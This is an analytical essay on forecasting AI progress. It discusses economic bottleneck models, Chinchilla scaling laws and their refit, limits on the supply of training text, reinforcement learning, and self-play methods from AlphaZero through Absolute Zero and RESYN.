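The growth economist Charles Jones and co-authors apply the same reasoning to whole economies. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People still have to decide what to compute. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". One example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

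Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, GDP is multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

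This result depends heavily on the assumption that "nothing else changed", which means that the people who used to do the cognitive work, and who earned half of all wages, now produce nothing. If they moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%.

In the full model, automation spreads from task to task and higher output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the American private sector since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the 2040 figure to 13%. In this model, weak links slow the explosion but prevent it only if some of them are permanent.

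The best evidence that σ is below 1 is that computers' share of national income has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, while computing power grew rapidly. When inputs are complements, the one that becomes more abundant receives a smaller share of income. The automation history used in the simulations is less reliable, because Jones and Tonetti had to ask ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

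### Does the slow part stay slow?

AI may come to do the slow part as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, total research cannot exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is what the human researchers would produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is near zero, the limit is ten times L, just as in Amdahl's law. With σ at 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model, it is about 370 times. The people all concentrate on the last 10% of tasks, and abundant work on the others partly makes up for what is still scarce.

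The 90% also keeps rising. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. With σ at 0.61, one doubling raises the limit about tenfold. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations to see what would stop AI progress from accelerating on its own. In 80% of them, the tighter constraint was how fast AI's research output per unit of computing power grows, and in the other 20% it was the tasks that only humans can do.

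This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's human share as fixed. It is weaker as a forecast because Tadepalli assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

Another reply is that people reorganise their work when part of it becomes faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law, which is about how much sooner a fixed job ends, with a 1988 law by the computer scientist John Gustafson, which is about how much more work fits into the same time. Suppose a machine with 100 processors spends 6 minutes of every hour on steps that it can't split up. In the other 54 minutes, it does work that would take a single processor 90 hours. That is a ninetyfold gain, compared with about ninefold for the 100-hour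 job above, because the steps that can't be split up were a tenth of the work in that job but are only about a thousandth of the work here.

A company with abundant AI programmers will probably attempt far more than it used to. That helps less if the slow part of the work grows along with the fast part. If an engineer has to review every program by hand, a hundred times as many programs need a hundred times as much reviewing.

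Defenders of trend extrapolation can also point out that past progress already included the slow parts. Researchers ten years ago also waited for experiments and sat in meetings, and AI still improved at the measured rate. A critic who subtracts those delays from the trend counts them twice. But a slow part that hardly mattered in the past can later cause most of the delay, as in the 100-hour job, where each doubling gains less than the last. Past growth also depended on people removing slow parts. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if Americans had automated no new tasks after 1950 and only improved the machines they had, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. The trend therefore includes both the slow parts and their removal at the old pace, and the dispute is over whether AI will speed up that removal.

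In the weak-links model, new ideas raise machines' productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that companies would direct their research at whichever tasks were holding them back. That seems right, especially as Jones says that weak links earn high returns. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which also criticises the model, forecasts robots that can do most ordinary labour by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, though energy might then become one. Most of the disagreement with Jones is therefore about when general-purpose robots will arrive, which is another timeline forecast and needs its own argument.

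### How a bottleneck stops binding

People can sometimes find a substitute for the scarce input. If researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run as from the full run, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI companies have also offset some of the shortage of human-written text with AI-generated solutions that a program can check. But a substitute that gives a one-off gain only postpones the shortage. In Whitfill and Wu's model, even the thousandfold gain doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating, unless researchers (or AIs) keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

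In other cases people redesign the process so that it needs less of the ingredient. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, many kept the central shaft that drove all the machines. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. AI companies can redesign faster than that. They can repeatedly improve an existing model with further training instead of waiting three months for a new training run, though Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this approach can go.

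A new source of progress can also make up for an old one that falls short, as reinforcement learning did when many people thought pretraining was running out. AI may then reach the target on the predicted date even though the mechanism behind the forecast failed. This makes no difference to someone who only needs the date, but the forecaster shouldn't trust the old mechanism more because the date was right.

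A bottleneck delays the target until either the ingredient or one of these workarounds arrives. Progress can be uneven in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that depends on two processes whose compute requirements add up, so that overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose both start at the same efficiency and AI improves only A₂. Overall efficiency rises quickly at first, then levels off before it doubles, unless AI starts to improve A₁ too. A forecaster who fits a trend to the fast period will probably predict too early a date, and one who fits it to the slow period may predict too late a date.

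### What a testable claim contains

Anyone who claims that a bottleneck will make progress slower than forecast should state what is missing, how fast it is growing, why growth in the driver will not supply it, and what observation would show the claim to be wrong. "AI lacks research taste" covers only the first of these, and vaguely. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. A critic can reply that such predictions are not what taste means, and the dispute can't be settled unless the critic said beforehand what would count.

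The claim about computing power for experiments can meet all four requirements. The missing input is enough large experiments to tell good ideas from bad ones. Adding AI researchers does not add chips, and better algorithms don't ease the shortage because they make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but the shortage eases only if the chips available for experiments grow faster than the largest training runs.

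The CES function also suggests a way to test the claim. If computing power and labour are complements, then as AI labour gets cheaper, companies should spend a growing share of their research budgets on experiments. If they instead spend a growing share on AI researchers, and still find better algorithms at least as fast as before, the two inputs are substitutes and the claim is probably wrong. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, so outsiders cannot yet carry out this test.

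## Scaling laws and the supply of training data

Researchers have measured the effect of pretraining more precisely than that of any other driver of AI progress. Pretraining also has an obvious possible bottleneck, because people have written a limited amount of text. With figures for the effect of pretraining and the supply of text, we can calculate how much a shortage of text should have delayed AI and compare that with what happened.

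The usual measure is a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. It gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that came next had probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the right token typically got a probability of about 14%.

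Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, of the amount of text and of the computation used. For the number of parameters N, their law is

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076,

so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) with no sign of bending. But each one holds only while the other ingredients are plentiful. If a company keeps enlarging its model without adding text, the gains shrink.

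A company with ten times the computation must therefore divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. By their account, the results differed partly because most of the earlier models were small, and partly because Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

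The correction made text a much more serious constraint. A millionfold increase in computation requires about 40 times as much text under the 2020 rule and a thousand times as much under the 2022 rule.

### The data limit in numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because a writer's next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

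Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. The published formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 data points off a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

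L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

This version agrees with the ratio of 20. Starting from Chinchilla's size, it gives these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1x | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10x | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100x | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 1.892 |
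| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100x | 1.886 |

Making Chinchilla ten times as large and training it on the same text would lower the loss by 0.045, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.020. Even an infinitely large model trained on that text would do slightly worse than a model ten times Chinchilla's size trained on ten times as much text.

These figures extrapolate well beyond the data, which came mostly from models with up to 16 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion tokens. The irreducible loss is also uncertain. Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 above it under the original constants and 0.16 above it under the new ones, so the refit removed almost a third of the apparent room for improvement. The advice to scale model size and training text together is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that it holds under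 various changes to the original analysis.

### From prediction error to ability

The model in the last row of the table takes a hundred times as much computation as the one in the first row, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. The formula doesn't predict whether the last model could do a job that the first could not, so a forecaster has to add that step.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used scaling trends to forecast AI progress through 2027 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted orders of magnitude. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, training computation grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added the equivalent of another 10- to 100-fold, for a total gain of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in effective computation. He compared GPT-2's abilities to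 a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-school student's. Accepting his forecast, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." Extending the trends gave another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. He argued that a second jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs and can do the work of an AI researcher.

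The lines on the graph show computation, but the school ages are a separate judgement. Aschenbrenner admits the comparison is highly imperfect. His evidence that five orders of magnitude produce a jump of this kind is one earlier jump of about that size.

Under the scaling law, each equal jump in computation lowers loss by less than the one before. If a company increases computation by five orders of magnitude and splits the increase evenly between model size and training text, the refitted formula predicts that about 87% of the avoidable loss will disappear. The next five orders remove 87% of what is left, so the second jump lowers the loss about an eighth as much as the first. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on ability rising steadily with each order of magnitude while loss improves by less and less.

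The last bits of loss may require the most understanding. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the dispute over this as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that a model can't predict the next paragraph of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* without grasping the gene-centred view of evolution. The Skeptic replies that models already beat people at predicting the next token, and that what matters is whether lower loss brings general ability. The Believer points to steady gains on benchmarks, but the Skeptic thinks many of those benchmarks reward memorised facts.

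The Skeptic uses a different method to get from loss to a target, and estimates the requirement at 10³⁵ operations. This is roughly the computation a scaled-up 2023 model would need to write something as long as a scientific paper that nobody could tell from a human's work. The 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used the human brain as its yardstick instead. The Skeptic's objection about data depends on this enormous 10³⁵ figure.

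### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. They multiply the number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page to get a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that 10–40% of web text is good enough for training, and that training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. If, say, a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion raw tokens are equivalent to about 300 trillion.

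The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues' fuller model gives a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Training sets would reach the limit about a year earlier if companies trained smaller models on more text than the optimal ratio implies, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

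Demand for text grows so fast that ten times as much usable text would last only about 2.6 years longer. Private messages and social media posts would add about a year and a half, even before allowing for their quality and the privacy of the people who wrote them. Paying people to write is hardly better, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

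But a shortage in 2028 would hold back only those targets that need more text than exists. At the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C operations uses about √(C ÷ 0.3) tokens. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Aschenbrenner expected physical computation to grow another 100- to 1,000-fold by the end of 2027, which would require about 80 trillion to 260 trillion tokens. That fits within the estimated stock, though at the upper end a single company would have to collect nearly all of it. Aschenbrenner was more worried than this calculation suggests. He thought that Llama 3, which Meta had trained on 15 trillion tokens, might already be using most of the standard web archive once duplicates were removed, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out."

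The 10³⁵ operations cited by Patel's Skeptic would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which the Skeptic says is five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, more than we seem to have. Under Villalobos and colleagues' later estimate of the stock, the requirement would be about 2,000 times the supply. Repeating data and making other one-off improvements could not close even that smaller gap.

Most of this disagreement about data is therefore about the target. Aschenbrenner's best guess amounts to about 2 × 10³⁰ operations at GPT-4's level of efficiency, 50,000 times less than the Skeptic's 10³⁵. The Skeptic's figure now looks far too high, because no company could have performed anything close to that many operations by September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But the Skeptic was estimating what it would take to scale up the methods of 2023, and by 2026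 companies also used other methods.

### Getting more out of the same text

In late 2024, scaling seemed to be slowing. The newsletter Understanding AI described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found the results of recent large training runs disappointing. OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved on its predecessors far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes claims by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the world had reached "peak data" and by Elon Musk that AI companies had exhausted all human data for training.

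Companies had several ways to get more out of their text, the simplest of which was to train on it more than once. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text or adding program code made up for losing as much as 75% of the text. Repetition stops helping after about 16 passes, according to work cited by Aschenbrenner. In the refitted formula, if repetition makes Chinchilla's text as useful as five times as much new text, the lowest loss that a model of unlimited size could reach falls from 1.892 to 1.859, a one-time reduction.

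Researchers have since looked for better ways to use spare computation on a fixed amount of text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) considers training on the same text more times, using larger models, and changing regularization, the techniques that stop a model from memorising its training text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also tests ensembles, in which several models trained on the same text pool their predictions. There would be little reason to do this work if computation were still scarcer than text.

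Images and video added less to theData supply than people had hoped. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. Even if all of it were as useful as text, the raw stock would grow only about fourfold, and demand growing at its old pace would use that up in less than two years.

Better text has probably mattered more than additional text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a representative public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. Newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, for which the optimal amount of text is only about 6 billion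 tokens, far less than is available. The result therefore shows that better text helps a lot, but not how far it can make up for a shortage in the largest training runs. The tests were also fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice.

Synthetic data, meaning text written by AI, has had mixed results. Villalobos and colleagues warned that models trained repeatedly on AI output can become more uniform and less realistic. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that, according to anonymous employees, synthetic data had made Orion too similar to earlier models. But Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from 2024, took about 40% of its training text from synthetic sources and beat GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics tests. Its synthetic data came to about 400 billion tokens, far less than the 10 trillion or more that the largest models need. Synthetic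 data works best where someone can check it, as in mathematics and programming.

### Where the computation went

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies also changed how they used their computers, spending heavily on experiments to find better training recipes before committing to long pretraining runs. The article describes how xAI instead relied on scale, pretraining Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model. Evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms.

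The largest change was the move into reinforcement learning, which trained models to reason at length before answering. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Someone tracking AI progress through pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress between the two models.

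Patel's Skeptic said that nobody had shown how to use reinforcement learning to raise a model's underlying abilities. That fairly described the public evidence in 2023 but was much weaker as a prediction, because GPT-4 had been out for only eight months. The Believer had also explained that the situation might change once a model could solve even one problem in a hundred, since training would then have a success to reward. One can still argue that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining put there, but models did become more capable without the extra text that the Skeptic thought they needed.

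### Pretraining in 2026

Pretraining was also still producing gains. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. At these rates, five months in 2026 brought as much improvement as the three years before.

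According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), OpenAI's figures confirm that pretraining never stopped working. They also show that progress on this measure was slow in late 2024, which makes the pessimism of that time easier to understand, but it was a mistake to expect progress to stay slow. That view lasted until just before OpenAI released the figures. On 10 November, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) described a new report from Stanford's long-running study of AI. The new report concluded that scaling was hitting its limits.

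The new trend is less than a year old, so it is poor evidence for where loss will be in 2028. It also covers only predictions of one company's code, and predictions of other kinds of text may not have improved as much. We also can't tell from a loss curve whether the improvement came from more computation, better algorithms or better data. But the supply of human text did not stop pretraining from improving in 2026, the first year in Villalobos and colleagues' range. This is consistent with their views. They expected companies to use up public text around the end of the decade, but thought that synthetic data, data from other fields and more efficient training would probably keep progress going.

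### The right date from a different driver

Aschenbrenner's deadline is the end of 2027, so nobody can grade his forecast yet. His projection for training computation, the forecast's main input, was roughly right at first. In mid-2025, public estimates put recent OpenAI and Anthropic models at a third to a half of the computation he projected, and xAI's Grok 3 at about twice as much as he projected. If AI can do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027, but mainly because of reinforcement learning, readers will still have to judge whether his forecast was good.

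Besides computation and algorithms, Aschenbrenner's forecast included "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious obstacles that keep a model from using what it already knows. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own mistakes, and that they could then think about a problem for far longer. He guessed, based on an experiment with the board game Hex, that 10,000 times as much thinking might be worth 1,000 times as much pretraining. He deserves credit for naming this second driver of progress before it arrived. But he had no trend line for it, so he based his date on the growth of effective computation.

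The reasons behind a forecast matter even when the date is right. One forecaster might give pretraining a 50% chance of reaching the target in time and, if it falls short, give other methods a 40% chance of making up the difference, for a total of 70%. Another might expect nothing from other methods and put the full 70% on pretraining. If reinforcement learning then reaches the target in time, both get the same score, but the first has a much better basis for the next forecast. Patel's forecast was closer to the first. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and said that the models would get nowhere near the required loss unless self-play or synthetic data worked.

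The claim that researchers always find a way around such limits is also a forecast, and it needs evidence of how often and how quickly new drivers of progress have appeared. Todd's count of one every year or two is some evidence, but it covers only a few years of very fast growth in spending. A forecaster who relies on it is also no longer extrapolating from pretraining.

Being wrong about what drives AI progress can also mislead people about what AI will be able to do by the forecast date. Pretraining on every kind of text should improve many abilities together, whereas reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answers.

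It can also mislead people who want to slow AI down. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss figures, he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would be useful but worse than other ways to slow down, partly because developers could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that companies under such a limit would have more reason to rely on reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed OpenAI to build o3.

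## Self-play and the need for a game with clear rules

A system that learns by self-play makes its own training data, so it can't run out of data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. If language models could learn the same way, their progress would depend mainly on computation, and a forecaster could ignore the shortage of training text. But AlphaZero relied heavily on the games' clear rules, which most human work lacks.

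### The AlphaZero loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built AlphaZero around a neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first its parameters are random, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats these steps:

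1. AlphaZero plays against its current self. Before each move it runs a search, playing out possible continuations in simulation. The search favours moves that the network rates highly and that it hasn't yet tried much.
2. The search returns new move probabilities, π, which reflect how often it tried each move. AlphaZero picks its move from these.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
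4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that stops the parameters from growing too large.

The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search shows that the move wins a rook and ends up trying it 60% of the time. Training pushes the network's 5% towards 60%. In similar positions, the network will now give the move a high probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead.

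Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to play the games that served as AlphaZero's training data, and only 64, of a newer type, to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

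Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero the rules and no advice about strategy, but the rules of a board game help a lot with learning. They are exact, so a program can simulate the consequences of any move without error, and with little enough computation to play millions of games. They also determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on a referee's opinion. Self-play adds an opponent of matching strength, which helps because a beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better.

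Games also make forecasting easier. Training rewards winning, ratings measure it, and the forecaster wants to predict it, so the capability measure matches the target.

### Predictable progress in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The board can be any size, so a researcher can make the game harder in small steps. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play one another. He used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating, a score that predicts which of two players will win.

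Between random play and perfect play, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points. A player trained with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Perfect play required seven times as much computation for each one-step increase in board size. Jones could predict the curves for larger boards from those for small boards, and the predictions improved with more boards.

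If training computation grew fourfold a year, as 80,000 Hours estimates it has for AI in general, perfect play would advance by one board size about every 1.4 years. Going from 9×9 to 13×13 would take about 2,400 times the computation, or between five and six years. We can calculate this because we can predict from the board size how much harder the next problem is, but we have no comparable measure of how much harder it is to do original research than to write a program.

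Jones found no sudden jumps, but warned that this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. These are also two-player board games in which both players see the whole board, so the results extend Jones's finding only a little.

Jones also measured how far extra search during play could make up for less training. A tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search. This Hex experiment is behind Aschenbrenner's guess that 10,000 times as much thinking might match 1,000 times as much pretraining. Jones's ratio would put the equivalent pretraining increase at about 2,500 times, so Aschenbrenner allowed some margin. But Jones varied search by a factor of only 512, and for any one network the benefit of more search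 eventually levelled off, so AlphaZero has to train on what the search finds to keep improving.

### AlphaStar needed human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. It has exact rules, a simulator and an undisputed winner, but these weren't enough for self-play from scratch to work. A player sees only part of the map, has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and must take thousands of actions before the game ends.

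In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain the difficulty using the example of an agent that has learned to fight on the ground. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it plays worse, so training discourages it from building more. The agent is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft worthwhile. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies.

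DeepMind therefore trained its system, AlphaStar, to imitate people first. The training set contained 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. At about ten minutes per game, that is more than 18 years of play. Imitation made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked players, and 44 days of reinforcement learning then raised that to 99.8%.

Even finding a suitable opponent was harder in StarCraft than in Go. StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent can keep beating its latest version while forgetting how to beat earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues had their agents play a league of almost 900 past and present versions, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others.

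A smaller experiment on one map tested how much the human games mattered. An agent trained without them reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. An agent trained only to imitate them reached 936. Then adding reinforcement learning raised the rating to just 1,020, or to 1,400 if training also penalised the agent for straying too far from human play. The human games were therefore useful throughout training as well as at the start. These runs were short and can't rule out that self-play from scratch would work with vastly more computation.

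Anyone who extrapolated from AlphaZero's few hours of training to StarCraft would have missed this bottleneck. It didn't delay DeepMind for long, since AlphaStar reached the top league less than two years after the AlphaZero paper. But DeepMind could work around it only because people had already recorded hundreds of thousands of good games.

### The bootstrapping argument

Pretraining lets a language model start by imitating a much broader range of human behavior than AlphaStar did. The bootstrapping argument is that the model can then improve on what it has imitated by learning from its own successes.

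The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an influential version of this argument in January 2025, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Scaling inference*. OpenAI had recently announced o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. Gwern said that much of the point of o1 was "to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A reasoning model may go down several dead ends before it solves a problem. The developer can cut these out and train the next model on the cleaned-up solution. That model then needs less thinking to solve similar problems and can use the rest on harder ones. The developer trains the following model on those harder solutions, and so on. Long thinking corresponds to AlphaZero's search, and training the next model corresponds to step 4 in the loop.

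*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, suggests that repeated rounds of this process might bring AGI sooner. It also suggests that outsiders might know less about the best models if companies use them for training instead of releasing them. Public benchmark scores would then lag behind the companies' best models, and a trend fitted to those scores would be out of date.

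Gwern was more cautious about what the method had achieved, commenting that o1-style training might turn out to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, unless the skills carry over to quite different tasks. Later models did get better, but we can't tell from their scores alone how much they learned from their predecessors' solutions.

The loop also needs some successes to start with, as AlphaStar's did. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution to train on. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.01%.

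### Who sets the tasks?

AlphaZero gets new problems by playing, but someone has to write the problems for a language model. In the discussion under *Scaling inference*, a commenter called LGS suspected that people wrote them for o1 and o3. If so, people would have to keep supplying harder questions with known answers, and training could not go far beyond what they could answer. LGS gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If it were a thousand times harder than any problem people could answer, a model trained this way would never solve it.

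A few months later, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own tasks. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would make the program return a given output, or write a program that fits a set of input-output examples, and Python checks its answer.

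To replace AlphaZero's evenly matched opponent, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model for proposing tasks it could solve only sometimes. A proposal earns 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 if the model solves the task in two of eight attempts, and nothing if the model always succeeds or always fails, because it then has nothing to learn from the task.

The training began with a single example, a program that returns its input. "Zero data" refers only to this stage, because the model's developer had already pretrained it, as Qwen2.5, on a great deal of human text and code. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6.

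Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving. This is encouraging for the bootstrapping argument, but results from three small models aren't enough to establish a scaling law.

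Learning to propose better tasks also mattered less than the comparison with AlphaZero suggests. When Zhao and colleagues had the model propose tasks but trained it only to solve them, its average score fell by just 1.4 points. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from practising on tasks that Python could check.

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a stronger model set the tasks. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write small programs that each generate endless puzzles of one kind, at adjustable difficulty, and check the answers. One such program makes grids of numbers and asks for the path from corner to corner with the lowest total. After filtering, they kept 418 programs and used 16,000 puzzles from them to train another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

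The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, and its score on the harder AIME competition rose from 9.8% to 14.0%. Using more kinds of puzzle improved the results even when the total number of puzzles stayed the same. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to write its puzzles, but it may not need one, because a model can write a program that finds the path with the lowest total weight through a grid far too large for the model to solve by reasoning alone.

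These experiments answer much of LGS's worry about the supply of questions, at least for puzzles and short programs, but they still need a reliable judge. He and colleagues found that training with checking programs improved the original model's score on a reasoning benchmark by 14%, compared with 4% when they relied on answers written by Claude without code or a checker.

### Formal proof as a game

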